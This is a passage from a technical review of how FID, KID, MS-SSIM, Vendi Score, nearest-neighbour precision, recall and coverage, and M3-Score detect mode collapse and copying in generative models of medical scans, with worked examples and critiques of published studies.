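where $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the differences between the real and generated averages of the feature, its square and its cube. The cubes bring in skewness, or how lopsided a distribution is. In the earlier example, the real feature has a long tail towards the rare variant and the single Gaussian has none, so the single Gaussian's KID is 21 instead of 0. The generator that drops the variant has a KID of 66, and the one that shifts every image has 44. (These values are not on the same scale as FID.)

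That is an improvement, but a slightly larger shift would also give 66. A generator can match all three averages with only two images. For example, the true KID is zero to within rounding if 76% of the output is an image with a feature value of −0.48 and 24% is an image with a value of 3.17. Exact copies of the real scans also score about zero.

KID is unbiased, but its variance is relatively high, which Chong and Forsyth thought was probably why few researchers had adopted it. Bińkowski and colleagues recommended averaging over many small samples, and in their tests they drew 1,000 images 100 times. Averaging gives a steadier figure, but redrawing images from the same 300 patients adds no new anatomy.

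KID is unbiased only if the images are independent, and slices from the same patient are not. With 20 patients and 200 slices each, about 5% of the pairs of real images come from the same patient. These pairs look unusually alike, which raises the second term and makes KID too high. Leaving out same-patient pairs, as well as comparisons of an image with itself, would correct this.

### Real scans as a yardstick

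An FID of 30 can't be interpreted on its own. The 2023 paper by Saad and colleagues lists chest X-ray GANs with FIDs of 0.687 (1,340 images), 8.02 (100,000 images), 139.6 (3,616 images) and 293.26 (number of images not stated). The lowest value is probably on a different scale.

Several choices besides the number of images can change FID:

- The feature extractor matters a great deal. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), the same generated chest X-rays had an FID of 50.14 with Inception features and 4.68 with features from a network trained on radiology images.
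- The area of the image matters too. *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity* (2026) calculated FID only on small crops around kidney tumours, because the rest of each scan was real. It notes that this gives much higher values than whole images do.
- Even the software that resizes the images can make a large difference, according to the review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021).

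The best baseline for a GAN's FID is the FID between two sets of real scans, computed with the same number of images, extractor and software. Jang and colleagues split 12,160 lung CT slices from 190 cases in half and got an FID of 2.05 between the halves. Images from PGGAN, a GAN that learns to make small images before large ones, scored 6.79, and images from a DCGAN scored 120.75. Without the 2.05 baseline, a reader could not tell whether 6.79 was close to the best possible score.

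However, the baseline of 2.05 is probably too low, because Jang and colleagues divided the slices at random and neighbouring slices from one patient often fell into different halves. Splitting by patient would measure how much two groups of real people differ, and PGGAN's 6.79 might then look better by comparison. Each half would contain only 95 patients, so the split would be worth repeating several times to see how much the baseline varies.

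A baseline is less necessary for KID because its expected value is zero when both sets come from the same distribution. Repeatedly splitting the data by patient still helps show how far KID varies from zero by chance.

### Does FID detect mode collapse?

FID usually rises when a generator loses a lot of variety. Jiang and colleagues state that it is "used to detect the intra-class mode dropping", and Jang and colleagues say that it catches mode collapse well because it compares covariances. But blur, noise or the wrong contrast can raise FID just as much, so a high score does not show that collapse is the cause.

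With the lung scans, for example, Jang and colleagues interpreted the gap between the DCGAN's FID and PGGAN's as a sign that the DCGAN's images had the wrong spread. But they published only the total FID for each model, and a difference in means could have produced the gap. When they measured fidelity and coverage separately, the DCGAN did badly on both.

Reporting the two terms of FID separately would take no extra computation and would sometimes help narrow down the cause of a high score. In the one-feature example, the generator that drops the variant gets 0.16 from the difference in means and 0.32 from the difference in spread, while the generator that shifts every image gets its whole 0.48 from the means. Blur can also change the spread, so the two terms alone would not establish the cause.

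A low FID is somewhat more informative. If a GAN scores close to a baseline split by patient, it is unlikely to have lost a common group of patients whose scans have clearly different extracted features. It could still have lost a variant that is rare or visible only in a thin artery.

On the bowel cancer slides, the best of Jiang and colleagues' GANs had FIDs between 32 and 88 for eight types of image, but 316 for the ninth, which showed background. They suggested that the background images were too complicated for the GAN to learn. The GAN may equally have produced one kind of background over and over, and neither FID nor KID can distinguish between these explanations.

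They added KID because they believed it deals with overfitting, which FID handles poorly. But KID corrects small-sample bias, and a generator that has memorised its training images can still get a nearly perfect KID score.

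## Metrics of variety within the generated set

FID and KID compare generated images with real ones, and both scores get worse when image quality or variety drops. Other metrics compare the generated images only with one another. If a GAN keeps producing the same angiogram, any two of its images will be nearly identical, and these metrics will detect this without any real scans. Judging a milder loss of variety still requires real scans to show how much the images should differ.

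### Structural similarity between random pairs

MS-SSIM (multi-scale structural similarity) measures how alike two images are by multiplying several comparisons together:

$$\text{MS-SSIM} = L^{\alpha}\,(C_1^{\beta_1} S_1^{\gamma_1})\,(C_2^{\beta_2} S_2^{\gamma_2})\cdots(C_M^{\beta_M} S_M^{\gamma_M})$$

The software compares the contrast, $C_1$, and the pattern of light and dark, $S_1$, of small patches at the same position in both images. It then halves the resolution and repeats the comparison, up to $M$ scales. At the coarsest scale, it also compares average brightness, $L$. The exponents are fixed weights. Identical images score 1, and images with nothing in common score about 0.

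Engineers used MS-SSIM to check how much compression had damaged an image. In *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016) used it to measure diversity. They had trained class-conditional GANs on photographs from 1,000 classes and wanted to know whether the GANs made more than one image per class. For each class, they averaged the scores of 100 random pairs of generated images. They admitted to "abusing" the metric, but argued that pairs with higher scores looked more alike. They also warned that it measures visible variety and is a poor proxy for the entropy of the generator's distribution.

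Averaged over all classes, the score was 0.05 for real photographs and 0.18 for generated ones. Odena and colleagues nevertheless reported that 84.7% of the classes had variety comparable to real data, because their lenient test passed any generated class that scored below 0.25, the score of the least varied class of real photographs. A generated class could therefore pass with 0.24 even if the real photographs of that class scored 0.05.

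Medical studies usually compare real images with other real images, and generated images with other generated images. *Evaluating the Quality and Diversity of DCGAN-based Generatively Synthesized Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery* (2022) used 354 pairs of real retinal images and 354 pairs of generated ones. *Adaptive Input-image Normalization for Solving the Mode Collapse Problem* (2023) used 670 random pairs of chest X-rays and treated a higher score for the generated images as a sign of intra-class collapse.

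### Real images set the scale

Real brain MRI scans can score very differently from one study to another. *Brain Imaging Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (Pinaya, Tudosiu and colleagues, 2022) and *Medical Diffusion* (Khader, Müller-Franzes and colleagues, 2022) each averaged MS-SSIM over 1,000 pairs. The table compares their results with those for other kinds of image. The figures for retinal scans and X-rays come from earlier studies listed by Saad and colleagues (2023).

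| Images | Real | Generated | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | 0.05 | 0.18 (GAN) | Odena and colleagues |
| Retinal scans | 0.17 | 0.19 (GAN) | Saad and colleagues |
| Chest X-rays | 0.50 | 0.53 (GAN) | Saad and colleagues |
| Brain MRI, UK Biobank | 0.654 | 0.9997 (GAN), 0.656 (diffusion) | Pinaya and colleagues |
| Brain MRI, Alzheimer's study | 0.810 | 0.9996 (GAN), 0.856 (diffusion) | Khader and colleagues |

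A score of 0.5 would therefore be normal for chest X-rays, a sign of severe collapse for photographs and suspiciously low for brain MRI. The score also varies with resolution. In *Modelling the Distribution of 3D Brain MRI using a 2D Slice VAE* by Volokitin, Erdil and colleagues (2020), real brain scans from one dataset scored 0.879 at 64 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per side, 0.797 at 128 and 0.702 at 256. *FlowLet* (2026) notes that the score depends on the range of ages requested from a conditional generator, and it advises against any absolute threshold. For example, a generator set to produce only brains aged 60 to 65 would look collapsed when compared with real scans of all ages.

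With a proper baseline, MS-SSIM is good at detecting gross collapse. Khader and colleagues found that their GAN's images were often identical. In Pinaya and colleagues' study, the GAN with an MS-SSIM of 0.9997 produced almost no variety, yet its FID of 0.023 was better than the 0.158 of a second GAN, whose MS-SSIM was 0.967. Both FIDs are tiny because the features came from a medical network.

The averaging procedure also varies. *Deep Generative Models for 3D Medical Image Synthesis* (2024) describes studies that compare a reference image with all the other generated images. Using every image as the reference in turn gives the average over all pairs, but with a single reference, the result depends on how typical that image is.

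Some papers calculate MS-SSIM between a real image and a generated one, where a high score is good. In *POWDR*, Tan, Addala and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to generate new brain tissue around real tumours and compared each result with the original scan. Their score of 0.82 outside the tumour measures resemblance to that scan and does not measure collapse.

### Sample size and type of image

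When Saad and colleagues tested how sample size affects FID, they also calculated MS-SSIM and cosine distance (which depends on the angle between two images' feature lists and is larger for less similar images). Neither score changed noticeably with sample size, but both differed greatly between X-rays, retinal scans and types of clothing.

The scores are stable because the average over random pairs has the same expected value for 50 independent images as for 5,000. A larger sample only reduces the variance. The result is therefore more convincing for these two scores than for FID, which has a sample-size bias.

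However, the images have to be independent. As with KID, pairs of slices from one patient raise the score, and an inflated baseline for real images can hide a collapse. The two images in each real pair should therefore come from different patients.

Saad and colleagues also found that their generated X-rays were more varied than the real ones by both measures, and called this better diversity. But a generator should only match the variety among patients, and in images 28 pixels across, the extra variety could easily be noise.

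### How little a rare group counts

Suppose 95% of patients have one anatomy and 5% have another. Two scans from the same group have an MS-SSIM of 0.6 on average, and two from different groups 0.4. A random pair comes from the same group with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, so the average for real scans is

$$0.905 \times 0.6 + 0.095 \times 0.4 = 0.581$$

If a GAN never produces the rare anatomy, every pair comes from the same group and the average is 0.600, which differs by only 0.019 from the average with the rare anatomy included.

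Random variation could mask a change that small. In Odena and colleagues' data, the scores of individual pairs typically had a standard deviation of 0.06 for real images and 0.08 for generated ones, so two averages of 100 pairs each would often differ by 0.01 by chance. For a variant found in 1% of patients, the change would be 0.004, which is too small to detect reliably even with 1,000 pairs.

These figures also assume that the rare anatomy looks clearly different, which makes the change in the average larger. If the groups differed only in a thin communicating artery, the similarity between them might be 0.59 instead of 0.4, and losing the 5% group would change the average by only 0.001.

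### Distances between network features

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features of two images rather than their brightness patterns. It runs both images through a network trained on photographs and compares their features at each position in several layers. It then adds up the squared differences, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, so a higher average over pairs of generated images means more variety.

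Better features may help with a thin artery, but averaging over pairs of images still gives a rare group little weight. For example, if the average distance is 0.4 within each of two groups and 0.6 between them, losing the group that makes up 5% of the images lowers the overall average from 0.419 to 0.400.

LPIPS, like MS-SSIM, can also compare generated images with real ones, and Tan and colleagues used it that way. To measure diversity, they generated several brains around the same tumour and averaged the cosine similarity of the raw voxel values over all pairs. A change in training lowered this average from 0.9947 to 0.9580, which is decent evidence that the change helped. But 0.9580 means little by itself, since any two aligned brain scans have similar voxel values.

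Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) advise against using average pairwise distance to measure diversity. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, they tested whether 21 measures correctly ranked collections of 10,000 items that differed in the number of categories, in how evenly the items were spread over them, or in how far apart the categories lay. Average pairwise distance did well on simulated data but only about half as well on sentences from Wikipedia. They tested no images, and the results for sentences changed with the network that supplied the features, so the finding may not carry over to LPIPS on scans.

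### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains. For $n$ images, the user chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical images and records the similarity of every pair in an $n \times n$ table, $K$. Dividing $K$ by $n$ gives a matrix whose eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. They act like the shares of different kinds of image, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

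$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

Take four images that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs:

$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0. The entropy is −2 × ½ ln ½, or ln 2, so the Vendi Score is 2, the number of different images. Four images with nothing in common would score 4, and four copies of one image would score 1. If images from different pairs had a similarity of 0.5 instead of 0, the eigenvalues would be 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the score would be 1.75.

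Average pairwise dissimilarity hardly rises when more kinds of image are added to a set that already contains many. Going from 10 equally common, wholly different kinds to 20 raises the average from 0.90 to 0.95 but doubles the Vendi Score. Friedman and Dieng found a molecule generator that produced clusters of exact duplicates. Its average dissimilarity was among the highest of the models compared because the clusters differed from one another, but its Vendi Score was the lowest.

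The Vendi Score is only somewhat better than the pairwise average at detecting the loss of a rare group. In the earlier example, with 1,000 images and similarities of 0.6 within a group and 0.4 between groups, losing the 5% group lowers the score from 33.3 to 31.0. This is a 7% change, compared with 3% for the pairwise average. The same real distribution would score 12.9 with only 100 images, so a fair comparison needs sets of the same size.

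*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of "orders", with the original as order 1. Lower orders give more weight to rare kinds of image. If each of the two groups consisted of one repeated image, the score would be 1.10 at order 2, 1.22 at order 1 and 2 at order 0. But order 0 counts every nonzero eigenvalue equally, so a trace of noise would count as much as a real variant.

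The similarity function also determines what a low score means. Friedman and Dieng tested two GANs on the stacked digits with 1,000 combinations. Both GANs produced all 1,000, but their Vendi Scores were 867 and 747, compared with 944 for the real data. An uneven mix of combinations explained only part of the shortfall, which they took as evidence that the Vendi Score captures more aspects of diversity than the mix. However, their similarity function compared only the probabilities that a classifier assigned to each combination. If the classifier had given every image a probability of 1 for a single combination, the score would have depended only on the mix. The rest of the shortfall must therefore come from images whose probability was split between combinations, as it would be for badly drawn digits.

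The features used for scans have to reflect the relevant anatomy. The Vendi Score did poorly in a brain MRI test described in a later section.

### The birthday test

In a group of 23 people, there is about a 50% chance that two share a birthday, although there are 365 possible dates. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the same principle to estimate how many distinct images a GAN can make. If it makes $N$ images equally often, the chance of a repeat in a batch of $s$ is about

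$$1 - e^{-s^2/(2N)}$$

A 50% chance corresponds to $N \approx 0.72\,s^2$, so the number of distinct images is of the order of $s^2$.

GANs almost never repeat an image exactly, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. They generated a batch, used a computer to find the 20 most similar pairs, inspected those pairs by eye and repeated the process with new batches. For a DCGAN trained on photographs of faces, batches of about 400 contained a near-duplicate at least half the time, which suggests that the GAN could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces. Its training set had more than 200,000 photographs. The near-duplicates did not closely match any training photograph, so the GAN had lost variety without memorising its data.

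The birthday paradox estimate of how many distinct images a GAN can produce can be far too low if the GAN strongly favours a few. A GAN that produced one image 10% of the time would probably repeat it within 20 draws, however varied the rest were. Arora and Zhang reasonably replied that favouring a few images would also be a fault. For rare anatomy, it matters more that the estimate barely changes when a GAN omits a variant. If the missing variant had accounted for 5% of the GAN's possible images, the batch size needed for a 50% chance of a duplicate would fall only from 400 to about 390.

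Wu and colleagues also objected that the test relies heavily on human judgement. That judgement is harder with scans than with faces, because people are good at noticing small differences between faces, and any two healthy chest X-rays may look like duplicates to someone without training. There are at least two sensible definitions of a duplicate scan:

- Two scans could count as duplicates if they match in nearly every detail. Under this definition, a GAN that repeated one patient's anatomy with a slightly different tilt or contrast each time might pass.
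- Two scans could count as duplicates if they appear to show the same patient. Wu and colleagues' test for faces and vehicles, which relies on a network that recognises individuals, works in a similar way. For scans, the network would have to learn to recognise patients.

The second definition is more clinically relevant, but it can make a faithful generator look collapsed. Akbar and colleagues' smaller brain dataset had 23,478 slices from 313 patients. A random batch of 22 of these slices would have about a 50% chance of including two from the same patient. A GAN that matched the dataset perfectly would get the same result, so a researcher should also run the test on the real training scans.

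The test also needs sharp images. Arora and Zhang could not apply it properly to a variational autoencoder because its faces were too blurry to tell whether two were the same. With a GAN trained on bedrooms, the most similar pairs were corrupted images that shared a noise pattern found in about 5% of the output.

### Noise and the wrong kind of variety

None of these scores measures whether the differences between images are anatomical. Friedman and Dieng acknowledge that random noise can get a high Vendi Score, and in medical imaging, artefacts have similarly made generated images appear more varied by MS-SSIM. Volokitin and colleagues trained the same type of GAN at several resolutions. At 128 voxels per side, it made the best-looking brains of any model they tried, but its MS-SSIM was 0.974, far above the 0.797 for real images, which indicates too little variety. At 256, its brains were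 full of blocky artefacts, yet its MS-SSIM of 0.711 was close to the 0.702 for real images and would, on its own, have indicated realistic diversity.

Reporting only the size of the gap between the generated and real MS-SSIM scores makes it harder to tell whether the generated images are too similar or too varied. *Integrating Anatomical Priors into a Causal Diffusion Model* (2025) gives each model's absolute percentage difference from a real score of 0.767. One diffusion model differed by 35%. A score 35% above 0.767 would exceed the maximum of 1, so the model must have scored about 0.50. Its brain images therefore seemed much more varied than real ones, although the paper describes them as "quite fuzzy". For most of the other models, including a GAN with a difference of 13%, a reader can't tell whether the score was above or below the real one.

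An MS-SSIM score far above the value for real images is strong evidence of collapse, but a score close to that value is only weak evidence against it unless the generated images are also realistic. *Beyond Representation Learning* (2026) reports MS-SSIM for brain MRI together with FID, precision and recall, which makes it easier to recognise variety that comes from artefacts.

Realistic images can still have the wrong kind of variety. Suppose 90% of patients have one anatomy and two variants occur in 5% of patients each, with the same similarities as before. A GAN drops one variant and generates the other twice as often, but every image is flawless. The average MS-SSIM rises only from 0.563 to 0.564, and the Vendi Score of 1,000 images falls only from 35.7 to 35.0. Neither change would stand out, and only a comparison with real scans could show that a variant was missing.

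## Metrics based on nearest neighbours: precision, recall and coverage

Neighbour-based metrics are based on close matches between individual real and generated images. For example, if no generated image is close to the real angiograms with neither communicating artery, these metrics can count those angiograms as missed. Most of the metrics come in pairs, with one score for fidelity and one for coverage.

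*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) introduced improved versions of precision and recall because FID combines fidelity and variety in one score. For example, two versions of StyleGAN had almost the same FID, although one made good faces with limited variety and the other made varied faces that were nearly all distorted.

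They also found classes of photographs, such as lemons and broccoli, for which BigGAN had a good FID although it missed much of the variety. Pictures of lemons differ little, so missing most of their variety raises FID only slightly. Scans of one body part are also fairly uniform, so a medical GAN could get a good FID while missing much of their variety.

### Real radii and generated radii

To calculate precision, the software draws a ball around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach that image's $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other real images. The balls are therefore smaller where real images are closer together. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball.

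Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn around a generated image, where the distances between generated images set the radii of the balls. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used $k = 3$ and 50,000 images of each kind, far more than most hospitals have.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed density and coverage, which both use balls around the real images. Coverage is the share of real images with at least one generated image inside their own ball. Let $x_i$ be one of $N$ real images, with radius $r_i$, and let $y_j$ be a generated image, with radius $s_j$. Then

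$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert \le s_j \text{ for some } j\,\}$$

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : \lVert x_i - y_j \rVert \le r_i \text{ for some } j\,\}$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". The only difference is whose radius counts.

Density replaces precision's yes-or-no test with a count of how many balls around real images contain each generated image. It divides this count by $k$ and averages the result over all generated images. A single oversized ball therefore matters less than it does for precision, but it can still distort the result. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) examined a generator with a density of 2.47, where the expected value for a perfect generator is 1. About 97% of the real photographs had no generated image inside their ball, but four unusual photographs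 had balls so large that each ball contained more than 10,000 of the 50,000 generated images. When they capped the radii, the density fell to zero.

### One stray image

Suppose that each image has a single feature, $k$ is 1, and the real images have the values 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, where the two groups of three could be two anatomical variants. A collapsed GAN generates only 0, 1 and 2. Every image, real or generated, is 1 away from its nearest neighbour in its own set, so every radius is 1. Recall and coverage are both 0.5, because no generated image is within 1 of 10, 11 or 12.

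Now suppose the GAN also makes one malformed image with the value 7. Its nearest generated neighbour is at 2, so its radius is 5 and its ball stretches from 2 to 12. The real images at 10, 11 and 12 are inside this ball, so recall rises to 1.0, although the GAN still makes nothing that resembles the second variant. Coverage stays at 0.5, because the radii of the real images have not changed and 7 is outside all of them. Precision falls from 1.0 to 0.75, so a reader who checked precision as well as recall would at least know that some images were poor.

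Recall can miss mode collapse even when every generated image is flawless. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes a generator that returns only two images, the two training images that lie farthest apart. With $k = 1$, the ball around each generated image extends to the other one, so it contains every training image, and precision and recall are both 1. On the number line, a generator that produced only 0 and 12 would also score 1 on both.

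The effect also occurs with trained GANs. Naeem and colleagues set aside the most unusual of StyleGAN's face and bedroom images, many of them distorted. Adding these back, about one for every ten ordinary images, raised recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%.

Recall is also slow to fall when modes become rare without disappearing. In another test, Naeem and colleagues started with ten equally common clusters and gradually shifted the generated points into one of them. Recall hardly changed until that cluster held 90% of the points, whereas coverage fell steadily. They found the same with handwritten digits. This is a serious weakness for medical images, because producing a variant far too rarely is also a form of mode collapse.

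### How to read a coverage score

A perfect generator does not have a coverage of exactly 1. If $N$ real and $M$ generated images come from the same distribution, the expected coverage is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{N - i}{M + N - i}$$

For large samples of equal size, this is close to $1 - 1/2^k$, or 0.5 for $k = 1$ and 0.969 for $k = 5$. A coverage of 0.5 would therefore be normal for large samples with $k = 1$, and the number line example shows only how the metrics respond to a stray image. Naeem and colleagues recommend $k = 5$. Recall has no such formula. In their tests, two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian distribution had a recall of only 0.67.

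The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a missing variant lowers coverage. Suppose that 100 of 500 real angiograms show neither communicating artery and have features clearly different from the rest. A GAN that never made this variant but was otherwise perfect would have a coverage of about 0.79 instead of 0.97. If it made the variant in 10 of 500 images instead of 100, coverage would be about 0.86. Losing a variant found in 1% of patients would lower coverage by only 0.01, and chance differences between samples of 500 could easily be that large.

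Coverage can be too high because one generated image may lie inside the balls of many real images. Salvy and colleagues' Clipped Coverage gives a real image full credit only if its ball contains at least $k$ generated images, and partial credit if it contains fewer. They rescale the score so that a set of 30% real images and 70% noise gets 0.3.

Salvy and colleagues tested a GAN that other researchers had trained on about 110,000 chest X-rays. It scored 0.03 on Clipped Coverage and 0.06 on Clipped Density, which measures fidelity, and they concluded that it was not fit for purpose. But these scores do not show that the GAN had collapsed. A generated image that lies outside the balls around all the real images cannot cover any of them, so poor fidelity lowers coverage too. The features also came from DINOv2, a network trained mostly on ordinary photographs. High fidelity with low coverage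 is much better evidence of collapse, and one GAN in the breast imaging contest showed this pattern in its images of fatty breasts.

### Ignoring untypical images

In *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021) dealt with outliers by ranking images by how typical they are. They trained a network to pack the features of the real images into a ball, with the most typical near the centre. α-precision, which uses no neighbour radii, is the share of generated images inside a smaller ball with the same centre that holds a fraction $\alpha$ of the real images. For a perfect generator, it equals $\alpha$ for every value of $\alpha$. If 90% of the generated images lie in the ball that holds 50% of the real ones, the generator is making too many typical images.

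β-recall keeps only the fraction $\beta$ of generated images closest to the centre of the generated set. It then counts the real images that have one of these inside their own neighbour radius. It therefore uses real radii, like coverage, and leaves out most stray images unless $\beta$ is close to 1.

The evidence on β-recall is mixed. When Alaa and colleagues gradually replaced the digits 1 to 9 with zeros, a summary of β-recall over all values of $\beta$ fell steadily, while ordinary recall did not change until only zeros were left. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) reports stricter tests on simulated clusters, which a metric passed only if it worked with 1, 8 and 64 features. The β-recall summary failed both when clusters disappeared one at a time and when nine of the ten clusters shrank together. Ordinary recall failed only when the clusters shrank together, and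 coverage passed both tests.

Coverage failed other tests, however, including one in which a single broad cluster replaced two separate ones. None of the six diversity metrics reacted correctly to that change. Räisä and colleagues concluded that these metrics can't show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. Salvy and colleagues designed Clipped Coverage partly in response. It passed the broad-cluster test and both tests with disappearing clusters, but failed several others.

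Precision and recall can also become unreliable when the number of features is large. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (2023) placed real and generated points on the surfaces of two spheres, one inside the other. The points never overlap, so precision and recall should both be low, but one of them was wrongly high, and which one depended on which sphere was larger. Changing $k$ did not help, and with more than 64 features neither did adding samples. Inception-v3 produces 2,048 features. Coverage failed a similar test by Räisä and colleagues, so measuring radii only around real points does not solve the problem.

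### One slice per patient

*M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) adapts these ideas to CT and MRI. Its features come from RadioDINO, a network trained without labels on about 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. It reports fidelity, memorisation and coverage separately, using features from different depths of the network. Fidelity is an unbiased kernel distance similar to KID, so lower is better. Coverage follows Naeem and colleagues' formula with $k = 5$.

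The test used 38,781 brain MRI slices from 1,251 patients with tumours. The reference set contained 500 slices, each from a different patient. Taking the first 500 files would have been easier, but because each patient had 31 slices, those files would have covered only 17 patients and could easily have missed rare variants.

Using many slices from each patient would also distort the radii. Most slices would have their five nearest neighbours in the same patient's scan, so the balls would reflect how much a brain changes from one slice to the next rather than how much patients differ. A perfect generator that made new patients would miss many of these small balls and score poorly on coverage.

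File order can also affect the result, because public datasets often group patients by hospital. When Nishankar and colleagues took slices in filename order, their two sets of real scans came from different sites, and M3-Score detected a difference between them. It detected none when they chose patients at random.

### M3-Score's results

The table shows the scores of five sets of 500 images, each compared with the same reference set.

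| Images | Fidelity distance | Coverage | Memorisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real brain slices from other patients | 0 | 0.970 | 0.478 |
| Diffusion model trained on the same dataset | 0.073 | 0.384 | 0.010 |
| Weaker diffusion model of brain MRI | 0.216 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Synthetic chest CT | 0.398 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic retinal images | 0.459 | 0 | 0 |

The abstract of *M3-Score* mistakenly attributes the diffusion model's 0.073 and 38% to the real slices. The real slices' coverage is 0.970, almost exactly the 0.969 expected from the formula. The weaker diffusion model generated a different type of MRI scan from those in the reference set, which may explain much of its poor result.

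Nishankar and colleagues interpret the first diffusion model's scores as a sign that its images are plausible but not diverse enough. That may be right, but a small, consistent difference in texture could also keep many generated images outside the balls around the real images. When they blurred real scans slightly, with a two-pixel radius, precision fell to 0.006, although the scans still showed the same patients.

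RadioDINO features do detect some difference of this kind. When images were ranked by distance from the centre of the real features, the AUC for separating real scans from the diffusion model's images was 0.819 with RadioDINO, compared with 0.555 with Inception features and 0.582 with CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures from the web. The AUC here is the chance that a random generated image lies farther out than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. This is good evidence that RadioDINO detects something the other features largely miss under this simple test, but it also makes the low coverage harder to attribute to missing anatomy.

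To compare recall with coverage, Nishankar and colleagues removed up to 80% of the diffusion model's images. Recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308 because the remaining images were farther apart and so had larger balls. Coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152. Recall rose and coverage fell at all twelve depths of the network.

The M3-Score study's test of mode dropping removed images at random, so the 100 images left would have roughly the same mix of anatomy as the original 500, with no mode deleted. Even a perfect generator's coverage would fall from 0.97 to 0.60 if it supplied 100 images instead of 500. A collapsed GAN can still produce 500 images, but they would be more crowded together. The test shows why recall and coverage should never be compared between sets of different sizes, but it provides little evidence about collapse. Deo and colleagues, by contrast, removed a real anatomical class. The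 M3-Score study also used only diffusion models, so it is unknown whether its results hold for GANs.

M3-Score's fidelity distance had strengths and weaknesses:

- Its average stayed between 0.072 and 0.075 for samples of 25 to 500 images, while FID fell from 169.5 to 67.3. With fewer than 500 images, however, FID varied less between repeated samples of the same size.
- Strong noise in a tumour changed it 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as the same noise in an equal area of healthy brain. For KID the ratio was below 1.1. But M3-Score did not react at all to weaker noise.
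- A black square over the centre of real scans gave a distance of only 0.044, less than the diffusion model's 0.073. Nishankar and colleagues consider this robustness, but a metric for medical images ought to react strongly when part of the brain is missing.

### Telling copies from coverage

Nishankar and colleagues measured how much copying raises coverage by replacing some of the diffusion model's images with real scans they altered very slightly.

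| Share of copies | Memorisation rate | Coverage | Fidelity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | 0.384 | 0.073 |
| 10% | 0.108 | 0.674 | 0.060 |
| 20% | 0.210 | 0.810 | 0.047 |
| 30% | 0.308 | 0.906 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.506 | 0.982 | 0.017 |

When half the images were copies, coverage was higher than for real scans of other patients. Only the memorisation rate indicated a problem. This rate is the share of generated images that are closer to a reference image than a typical reference image is to its own nearest neighbour.

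Alaa and colleagues' authenticity score uses a similar test. For each generated image, the software finds the nearest training image and measures how far that training image is from any other. If the generated image is closer than that, it counts as a copy. Authenticity is the share of generated images that do not. (Deo and colleagues describe it as the share outside the real distribution, which is a different quantity.)

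Alaa and colleagues applied the score to the 16 entries in a contest to generate synthetic intensive-care records. The winning entry had only added noise to the real records. It did well on precision and recall but was among the least authentic.

Neither copying score means much without a baseline from real patients. The memorisation rate was 0.478 for real scans of other patients, nearly the same as the 0.506 for a set in which half the images were copies. If training images lay at random along a line, authenticity would classify two-thirds of new images from the same distribution as copies, and with many features the share would be closer to half. A perfect generator that copied nobody could therefore have an authenticity near 0.4, which Alaa and colleagues interpret as meaning that 60% of patients may have personal information exposed. Evidence of copying is more convincing when the generated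 set lies closer to the training scans than scans of new patients do.

The comparison should also include every training image. Nishankar and colleagues trained their diffusion model on all 38,781 slices but looked for copies of only the 500 in the reference set. A copy of any other slice would usually look like a scan of a different patient, and such scans fall below the threshold about half the time. The model's rate of 0.010 therefore rules out exact copying on a large scale, but not a few exact copies or many with slightly altered texture. Akbar and colleagues searched all the training slices for the closest match, which was a better way to find such copies.

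## Which features the metrics look at

FID, KID, recall and coverage compare features extracted from images, so they can respond to a missing group of patients only if those features separate that group from everyone else. Inception-v3 learned its features from photographs. A common argument is that metrics using them may therefore fail to respond when a disease is missing, and that a network trained on medical images should do better and replace it. The evidence for the concern about Inception-v3 is much stronger than the evidence that a medical network does better.

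### Separating the missing group

Dropping a variant raises the FID very little if its features differ only slightly from those of other patients. In the earlier one-feature example, a tenth of patients had a variant whose average feature value was four standard deviations from everyone else's, and dropping it gave an FID of 0.48. If the averages were only one standard deviation apart, the FID would be 0.012, a fortieth as much.

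When the features distinguish the groups well, a large loss is easy to detect. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) reports an experiment on ImageNet, the 1,000-category photograph collection used to train Inception-v3. Reducing the number of categories in a set of 50,000 real photographs from 1,000 to 100 raised FID from 0.76 to 35.46 and lowered recall from 0.711 to 0.362. Precision stayed near 0.75, as it should, because every photograph was still real.

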